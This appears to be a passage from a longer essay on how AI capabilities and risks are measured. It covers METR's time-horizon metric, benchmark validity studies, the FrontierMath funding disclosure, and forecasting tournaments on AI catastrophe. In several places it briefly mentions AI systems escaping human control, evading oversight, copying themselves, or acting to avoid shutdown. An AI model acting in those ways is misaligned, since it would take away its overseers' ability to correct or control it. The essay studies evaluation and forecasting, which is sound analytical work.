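The small number of qualified people also limits independence, because a reviewer may well be a former colleague of the people under review. METR's staff page now lists Greenblatt, whose team at Redwood would have been an obvious choice to check METR's work.

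### Newer promises of access

On 15 October 2026, while the work on the pace of research was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It argues that the company can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. Anthropic had also signed an accord at the White House in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

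Anthropic asks evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. A firm of Accenture's size hardly depends on one partner, but unlike METR, it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

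METR has also been pressing for better conditions, and said in its review of the February report that it wanted companies to give up general vetoes and keep only the right to redact. Anthropic had engaged the October reviewers before its announcement, and they expected future work to be done on different terms. The November assessment shows that the change is real, but Anthropic still kept most of the evidence private without needing a veto.

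Cotra (2026) doubts that access is the main thing missing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with rules known in advance. AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. On this view, a METR employee embedded at Anthropic could read every internal file and still have no agreed rule for passing or failing the company. Cotra thinks such standards can develop only if many people can see the evidence and argue about it.

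## How evaluation bodies turn model behaviour into accepted measurements

When METR judged how fast AI research was moving at Anthropic, readers had to take much of the judgement on trust, because the company had redacted most of the best evidence. METR is better known for its "time horizon", a measurement that outsiders can check. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a set reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current figures and links to the analysis code and raw data, so anyone with the right skills can recompute the figures.

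### Tasks, people and runs

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They started with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest is to pick the right file from a list of four names, which takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data between formats took people 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster took eight hours, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours. A program scores every attempt, so nobody has to judge its quality.

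METR then had to find out how long each task takes a person. For most of the longer tasks, it hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others. People made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The official length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives slow workers less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour long, while an ordinary average would make it 75 minutes. For 21 tasks, METR had no successful timed attempt, so its researchers estimated the length.

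Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR recorded every run as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the model had to reach roughly the level of a competent person to succeed.

### Reading off the 50 per cent point

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to this decline:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

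Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of *h* and β are those that best fit the recorded successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon.

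Suppose the best fit for a model is *h* = 60 minutes and β = 0.7, with base-2 logarithms so that each step doubles the task length. The curve then predicts the following.

| Time the task takes a person | log *h* − log *t* | Multiplied by 0.7 | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −2 | −1.4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | −3 | −2.1 | 11% |

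The invented model has a time horizon of one hour at 50 per cent reliability and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures are close to the real ones for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, which had horizons of 59 minutes and about 15 minutes. The shorter figure gets much less attention, but it is the relevant one for an employer who needs work done properly four times out of five.

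The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a human takes to do the task, and the calculation ignores how long the model takes.

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date and found that horizons had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They were more confident in this trend than in the figure for any one model. If their tasks were unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the doubling time could still be about right.

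### How the number travelled

The chart quickly became famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting it on X. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire". They also say that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. METR even used time horizons to check company documents, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

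METR was careful at first. In its March 2025 announcement, which shares the paper's title, it wrote that AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's, and that it was unclear how the rapid growth in capabilities "corresponds to real-world impact". Eleven months later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

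That sentence leaves out nearly everything about the test. METR had measured software tasks that a program can score, and a model with a horizon of an hour fails half the tasks of that length. The original title made the mistake easy because it mentioned only "long tasks". Kwa, West and colleagues later improved it by adding one word, making it *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The revised version gives a doubling time of 207 days.

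"Twice as good" also assumes a consistent scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a claim such as "this model was a big leap" needs units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has them. Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and appear as equal steps on the chart.

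Other qualifications concern the tasks and people METR chose. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points. Models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which supports the trend, but only for tasks in the lower half of the messiness scale.

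METR also tested models on five real problems in its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these problems as the code's maintainers did, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. So if a repair counts as five hours of human work, someone who knows the code might finish it in an hour or less. "Human working time" in METR's figures mostly means the time taken by a skilled person who is new to the code, so a company thinking of replacing experienced staff should expect less from a model than its time horizon suggests.

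### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 the best models were close to passing every task METR had, so the tasks could show that these models were capable, but not how capable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Within weeks METR estimated that Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the exact figure literally.

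METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November, and state in the paper's title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, up from a little over threefold at the old rate. A working week is about 40 hours, near the top of the range Cotra had thought likely.

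The models did worse on the work in the update that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found a similar pattern in other data. Progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models on them automatically.

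Both news reports say METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months. Readers who don't know this will think the pace has hardly changed, when it has nearly doubled.

Measurements of longer tasks are weaker because it takes so many hours to have people attempt them. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. For a task of one working week, that is 160 hours of skilled labour, so 16 such tasks would take more time than all the human attempts in the original paper. The alternative is to have experts estimate a task's length. Nguyen and Fithian report that by May 2026 such estimates had supplied the length of 29 per cent of METR's tasks, up from about 12 per cent in the 2025 paper, so "about a working week" is best read as a rough size.

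*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis published on 29 November, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

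METR's method also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, though they would presumably have needed longer to finish it. Counting them raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, so leaving them out had made the models look weaker than they were. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might affect even the doubling time, and asked METR for it.

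### Does a test measure what its name says?

Psychologists use the term **construct validity** for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They needed the idea because they test things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A written exam called "driving ability" might give the same person the same mark every time and still be a poor measure of whether she can drive. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, makes the same distinction for AI tests, where a repeatable score can still miss much of what the test is supposed to cover.

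Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) do in this respect. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, including what its authors claimed to measure and how they had chosen the test questions.

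About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues describe how reusing existing problems can make a benchmark misleading. Some benchmarks take problems from a school mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on them and still struggle with larger numbers. The review's exact percentages are uncertain, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But this uncertainty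 is hardly enough to overturn the finding that most papers, 84 per cent by the review's count, made no statistical comparisons.

By these standards the time horizon is better than most benchmarks. METR defines the quantity exactly, compares models with people and publishes confidence intervals. The measure is weaker as a guide to work in general because it relies on scored software tasks, and evidence from Epoch AI suggests that the gap between the two is large. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its combined index of benchmarks.

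Tests can be even less suited to their purpose when a regulator wants to know about danger. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the risks listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which include dangerous capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and bad tendencies, such as making things up. They used an AI model to sort the questions into these categories, after checking its method against 597 questions that people had labelled. On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned making things up and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

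The zero is less surprising given what the collection contained. Two sets of questions, one on general knowledge and one on social bias, made up almost 90 per cent of it, and such questions wouldn't be expected to show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks, and the collection didn't include tests such as METR's. The study shows that a company could report excellent scores on these six well-known benchmarks without providing any evidence about those three dangers, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for loss of control.

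Safety tests have a related problem. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them. They found that 81 per cent covered only risks their designers already knew about, typically with fixed prompts, and that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, which count a rude reply and a recipe for poison as one failure each.

### Who controls the tests

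Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that these faults have lasted because benchmarks are useful to powerful institutions. Benchmark scores determine which model counts as the best, and the winner gets customers, citations and public trust. Since competitive models cost so much to build, the winners are mostly rich companies. Other researchers then design systems to score well on the same tests, so whoever sets a popular test also influences what people build. Popular benchmarks have come mainly from elite Western institutions, and some contain far more questions about Western places and about men than about other places and people.

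This claim draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that injustice can arise from many ordinary, individually defensible decisions without anyone intending harm. A small laboratory that reports its score on the usual benchmark is behaving sensibly, and so is the journal that asks for the score. Together they make it harder to work on anything the benchmark does not measure.

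This is close to Foucault's view that power produces knowledge as well as restricting it, which also fits METR. METR's choices about what to measure matter even if it is unbiased. Its staff chose software tasks, and many readers came to treat progress on those tasks as "AI progress". METR also decides which models to measure, and warns that it may skip some releases for lack of capacity.

Branford and Kraft go further and say that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and make outsiders feel unqualified to take part. Their own evidence makes this hard to accept, because it shows that outsiders can correct a flawed measure when it is public. Bean and colleagues could find fault with 445 benchmarks because their creators had published them. Nguyen and Fithian could improve on METR's curve because METR had released its results, and ErnestScribbler could do the same without belonging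 to a major institution. If a chief executive decides privately that a model seems safe enough, outsiders have no published results to check or correct.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For violence and extremism, their table gives a refusal rate of 0.806, a frequency of 0.0079 and a result of about 0.0115. But the share not refused is 0.194, and 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015. The entry for sexual content is also wrong, and once both are corrected, sexual content is the more common problem of the two, the opposite of what the table shows. Readers can check this with a calculator because the paper includes the inputs.

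This defence has limits. Few of the people who were told that AI is getting "twice as good" will read the correction in a paper on regression curves. Openness can also spoil a test, since a company may train its models on the published questions, by accident or on purpose. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason, so outsiders can check its calculations more easily than the tasks themselves.

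In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 26 benchmarks on how well each guards against 57 ways of misleading its users, and found significant risks in all of them. They give a benchmark points for keeping its answers private or restricting how often developers can run it, while recognising that both make it less useful to researchers. They also let benchmark authors contest the scores, which opens the researchers' own assessments to public correction too.

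### FrontierMath and the funder nobody knew about

If a test has to stay private, outsiders need to know who can see it. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI paid expert mathematicians to write. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and cited its FrontierMath score as evidence of a breakthrough. According to Branford and Kraft, it later emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems.

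OpenAI's undertaking mattered because a model that has seen the problems in training may remember the answers, which makes its score weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. The score was a fair result if OpenAI kept its word and worthless otherwise. Branford and Kraft give no evidence that OpenAI broke its word, so their claim that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" is too strong. But because of the secrecy, people who thought Epoch was independent of OpenAI had no reason to ask whether the company had seen the problems beforehand.

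With disclosure at the start, readers would have known to wait for a test on problems that OpenAI had never had, and Epoch would have had a reason to get the promise in writing, though the score would have been no more accurate. METR handled this better in its Anthropic assessment by telling readers that evidence was missing and who had removed it.

The dispute now matters less to whether OpenAI's models can do mathematics. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier. It also says that the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems, which is better evidence than any exam score because nobody had the solutions to leak. That evidence can't show whether o3's 2024 score was clean. Epoch now also runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark whose answers no funder can have seen in advance.

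## How forecasting platforms give probabilities authority

Forecasts are a good test of expertise because nobody can leak the answers beforehand. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began such a test in the 1980s, after noticing that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war. He collected predictions, waited for the outcomes, and found that specialists did little better than chance. He later identified a small group who did much better and called them superforecasters. People listen to superforecasters because their earlier forecasts came true, which seems a better reason than the post they hold, the reason French courts listened to psychiatrists.

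### From a question to a score

A forecast can be scored only if someone can settle the question. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, asked when a major government would restrict an AI model. It first had to write resolution criteria, the rules for what counts as a yes. Only the US, the UK and the EU counted, and only if they restricted a system's initial public release on safety grounds. The institute then combined participants' forecasts by taking the median, or middle, answer. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it reported that the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of such a restriction by 2030. Someone eventually has to declare what happened and score the forecasts.

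Platforms differ mainly in who forecasts and what they get for being right. Metaculus (2026) combines its users' forecasts into a "Community Prediction" and runs tournaments with small prizes. The institute chooses its participants and surveys them as a panel. On money markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a set amount, such as $1, if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the chance is 40 per cent, she expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and purchases like hers push the price up. People read the price as a probability, much as eighteenth-century officials judged policy by the price of grain. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that these markets grew in 2026 from "an obscure hobby to a multi-billion dollar industry".

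Combining forecasts usually helps, but how much depends on whose forecasts are combined. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI programs with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. The ten best programs together finished almost level with the professionals, while all 274 programs together trailed by about 12 points per question.

There is good evidence that crowds do well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Overall the forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20 per cent chance, for instance, happened about a fifth of the time. But the researchers found systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas.

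### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who says 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

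Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. For a forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent, the table shows the average score she should expect from different answers, with the squared gap and with the plain gap.

| She says | Squared gap | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
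| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the plain gap she does best by claiming to be certain. With the squared gap she does best by saying what she thinks. This holds for any probability. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is the penalty for an inaccurate probability, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

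This assumes the forecaster wants a low average score. In a tournament that pays only the winner, she may do better by exaggerating, because a lucky run of extreme forecasts can beat careful ones.

### When the chance is small

The penalty (*p* − *q*)² becomes tiny when both numbers are small. Suppose the true chance of some event is 3 per cent, and one forecaster says 3 per cent while another says 0.4 per cent. Their expected scores differ by (0.03 − 0.004)² = 0.000676 per question, and luck easily hides a difference of that size:

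- If the event doesn't happen, which is the result 97 times in 100, the forecaster who said 0.4 per cent scores better by 0.000884, although she was wrong about the chance.
- If it happens, she scores worse by 0.051116.
- The difference between the two scores therefore varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.052 × √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.00887.
- Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.00887/√*n*. For 0.000676 to be two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, √*n* must be about 26.2, so *n* is about 690.

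About 21 of those 690 events would happen. An insurer can collect a series like this for house fires, but human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

Real-money prediction markets have the same problem in a cruder form. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests putting 100 questions about AI on Polymarket, each backed by $1 million to make trading easy. A reader objected that nobody would put real money on a position they "literally cannot win". A contract that pays out on extinction is worthless to the buyer even if she thinks extinction is likely.

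A bet on a lesser catastrophe could pay, but perhaps not for decades. A guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today to someone who can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere. Unless the market pays interest, the price of such a contract will be low whatever traders believe about AI.

### The tournament of 2022

The figures of 3 and 0.4 per cent are close to the probabilities of human extinction given by AI experts and superforecasters, respectively, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI and other dangers. They forecast individually, then revised their answers while debating in teams, and could win prizes for good written explanations. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians.

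| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI extinction, according to those best at predicting other people's forecasts | 0.088% | 0.24% |

The last row comes from the institute's attempt to score forecasts that nobody could check for decades. For questions beyond 2030, it used a method it called reciprocal scoring, asking participants to predict what the others would say and rewarding those who came closest.

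People who were better at predicting their colleagues' opinions gave lower risk estimates, which would favour the low estimates if this skill goes with being right about the world. Hadshar is cautious about that inference. Superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The top group also included only five AI experts. Mendel could have scored very well by predicting that other biologists would ignore him, but his score would not have shown whether he was right about peas.

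The arguments were familiar. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, partly because millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to reach. Others replied that an AI might act first to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that people need, and that it might need to succeed only once.

Different expectations about the speed of progress explain only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants considered a world in which machines could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

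In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when any embarrassment from being proved wrong is far off. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This group also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

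Participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by then. Commenters also pointed out that about half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruists use forecasting partly to build a community, and 42 per cent of the experts had attended one of their meetups, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, according to the comments.

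The wording of a question may matter more than any of this. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") rather than as a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. But if wording changed their answers by even a factor of a thousand, it could account for far more than the gap between 0.38 and 3 per cent.

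In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with eleven people who doubted that AI was an existential risk and eleven who were worried, this time to find out why they disagreed. The two groups still disagreed when asked about an outcome less extreme than extinction. The median worried participant gave a 32 per cent chance that more than 60 per cent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1 per cent.

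### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which the institute reviewed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. As single forecasts, those probabilities would have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Across that question and three about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

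The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, even though that result seems to favour the experts. Both had been too optimistic about green technology, for instance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which also makes the forecaster who says 0.4 per cent look good.

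The institute also found that the more accurate forecasters didn't take a particular view of the long-term risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero.

### The expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a prize of a million dollars. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. As late as that summer, top forecasters had put the chance of AI solving such a problem within the year at only 5 per cent. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field of AI "a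 forecasting anomaly".

METR's time horizons are a similar case. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, as the institute acknowledges in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists had been revising their views in the right direction, since those who had answered nine months earlier now expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040.

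In the next survey, on risk, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. Their estimate for 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid. They gave a 62 per cent chance of a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. Superforecasters gave it 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

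AI experts in the 2022 tournament had estimated a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The two studies had different participants, so their results don't show that experts have since become less worried.

The survey of June and July 2026 covered the benefits of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The experts also associate rapid progress with five times the risk of a catastrophe.

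### What a track record is good for

Probabilities like these can direct a lot of money. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at 15 per cent if human-level AI arrives by 2070, and promised $500,000 for an analysis that moved this to 7 or 35 per cent. Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, said a panel of superforecasters would check the fund's judging. He conceded that they had proved themselves only on shorter-term events, but he thought of them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

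That is a sensible use of superforecasters. A good record shows that someone weighs evidence carefully and doesn't confuse "unlikely" with "impossible", and those habits should help somewhat with any question. But the tournament's results don't support treating superforecasters' figure for 2100 as more accurate than an expert's.

AI forecasters now make the problem worse. ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, rates accuracy on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 50. Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. The people answered their questions in 2024 and the systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. But other evidence supports the result. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) counts five AI agents among the top ten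 in a Metaculus tournament in August. He had argued a year earlier that such systems couldn't compete.

The institute has drawn on this success to publish AI models' forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a median probability across four leading models of 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100, more than double what LEAP's experts said. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5 per cent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra).

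In 2022, superforecasters put the probability at 0.73 per cent by 2050. The models had four more years of information, which may explain much of the difference. But the four models made their forecasts at the same time, and those still differ by a factor of five. At most one of them can be right, and nobody can tell which from their scores on elections and interest rates.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that governments have to choose which risks to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions, and they argue that extinction forecasts are far too unreliable to guide that choice. They are right about any calculation that multiplies the value of the future by 3 per cent, because using the superforecasters' number would make the answer eight times smaller.

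The objection doesn't apply to every use of the tournament. When participants divided a hypothetical extra $10,000 among the risks, both the sceptical and the worried forecasters gave AI the largest share. That agreement is useful to a minister deciding what to fund, even if neither group's probability is reliable.

### Who decides what happened

On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's survey on risk closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The institute decided that this did not count as a government restricting an AI model, although most people would call it one. Its reason was that the question was about restrictions on a system's initial release, and these models were already public.

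The decision follows from the wording, which the institute had fixed before anyone knew what would happen. This is the main protection that resolution criteria offer, and Anthropic's survey of its own staff would have been better with something similar. But the 50 per cent forecast covered a narrower event than a headline would suggest. A reader who remembers only "experts see even odds of a government restriction" will misunderstand both the forecast and its score.

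Some events are so hard to define that the criteria for judging a forecast depend on somebody's opinion. One question in the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. LEAP instead asks whether most of its own panelists will agree that such a system exists, according to a written definition. The median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance before 2100. This differs from the chance that the system will exist, because the panel could be wrong, and its members help to decide the outcome they are forecasting. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected to how it presented answers to a question of this type, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report.

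A platform's authority still depends partly on status, the last item on Foucault's list. Forecasters earn their status through scores, but the scores depend on somebody who is entitled to say what happened. Metaculus can also annul a question. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which sets expert, Metaculus and AI forecasts side by side, follows the platform by dating each resolution or annulment from when Metaculus recorded it rather than when the event happened. People have more reason to exploit loose wording when money is at stake, and Alexander complains that prediction markets are constantly "gaming resolution criteria".

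Whoever chooses the questions also has power, though it is less visible. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* praises forecasts for giving everyone a shared picture of the future, but warns that this makes them tempting to use as propaganda. An organiser could ask leading questions or pick forecasters who already agree with it. The overall impression could then be misleading even if every forecast were honest.

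### Forecasts that change the future

Forecasts about AI, unlike forecasts of an eclipse, can affect what happens, because they reach the people who build, fund and regulate it. Harford remarks that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that you can be certain where someone will be tomorrow only if you make them go there. Harford is uneasy that the most accurate forecasts may soon come from systems that the world's most powerful companies control.

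A warning can also prevent what it predicts. The proposal for Polymarket questions includes funding that donors would release automatically when a trusted forecast reaches a threshold. Suppose donors promise $100 million for cyber defence if the forecast of a major AI-enabled attack reaches 5 per cent, and the true risk is 6 per cent without the money and 1 per cent with it. If forecasters say 6 per cent, donors release the money and the risk falls to 1 per cent. If they say 1 per cent, donors release nothing and the risk stays at 6 per cent. Neither forecast is accurate once published, but the first is much more useful.

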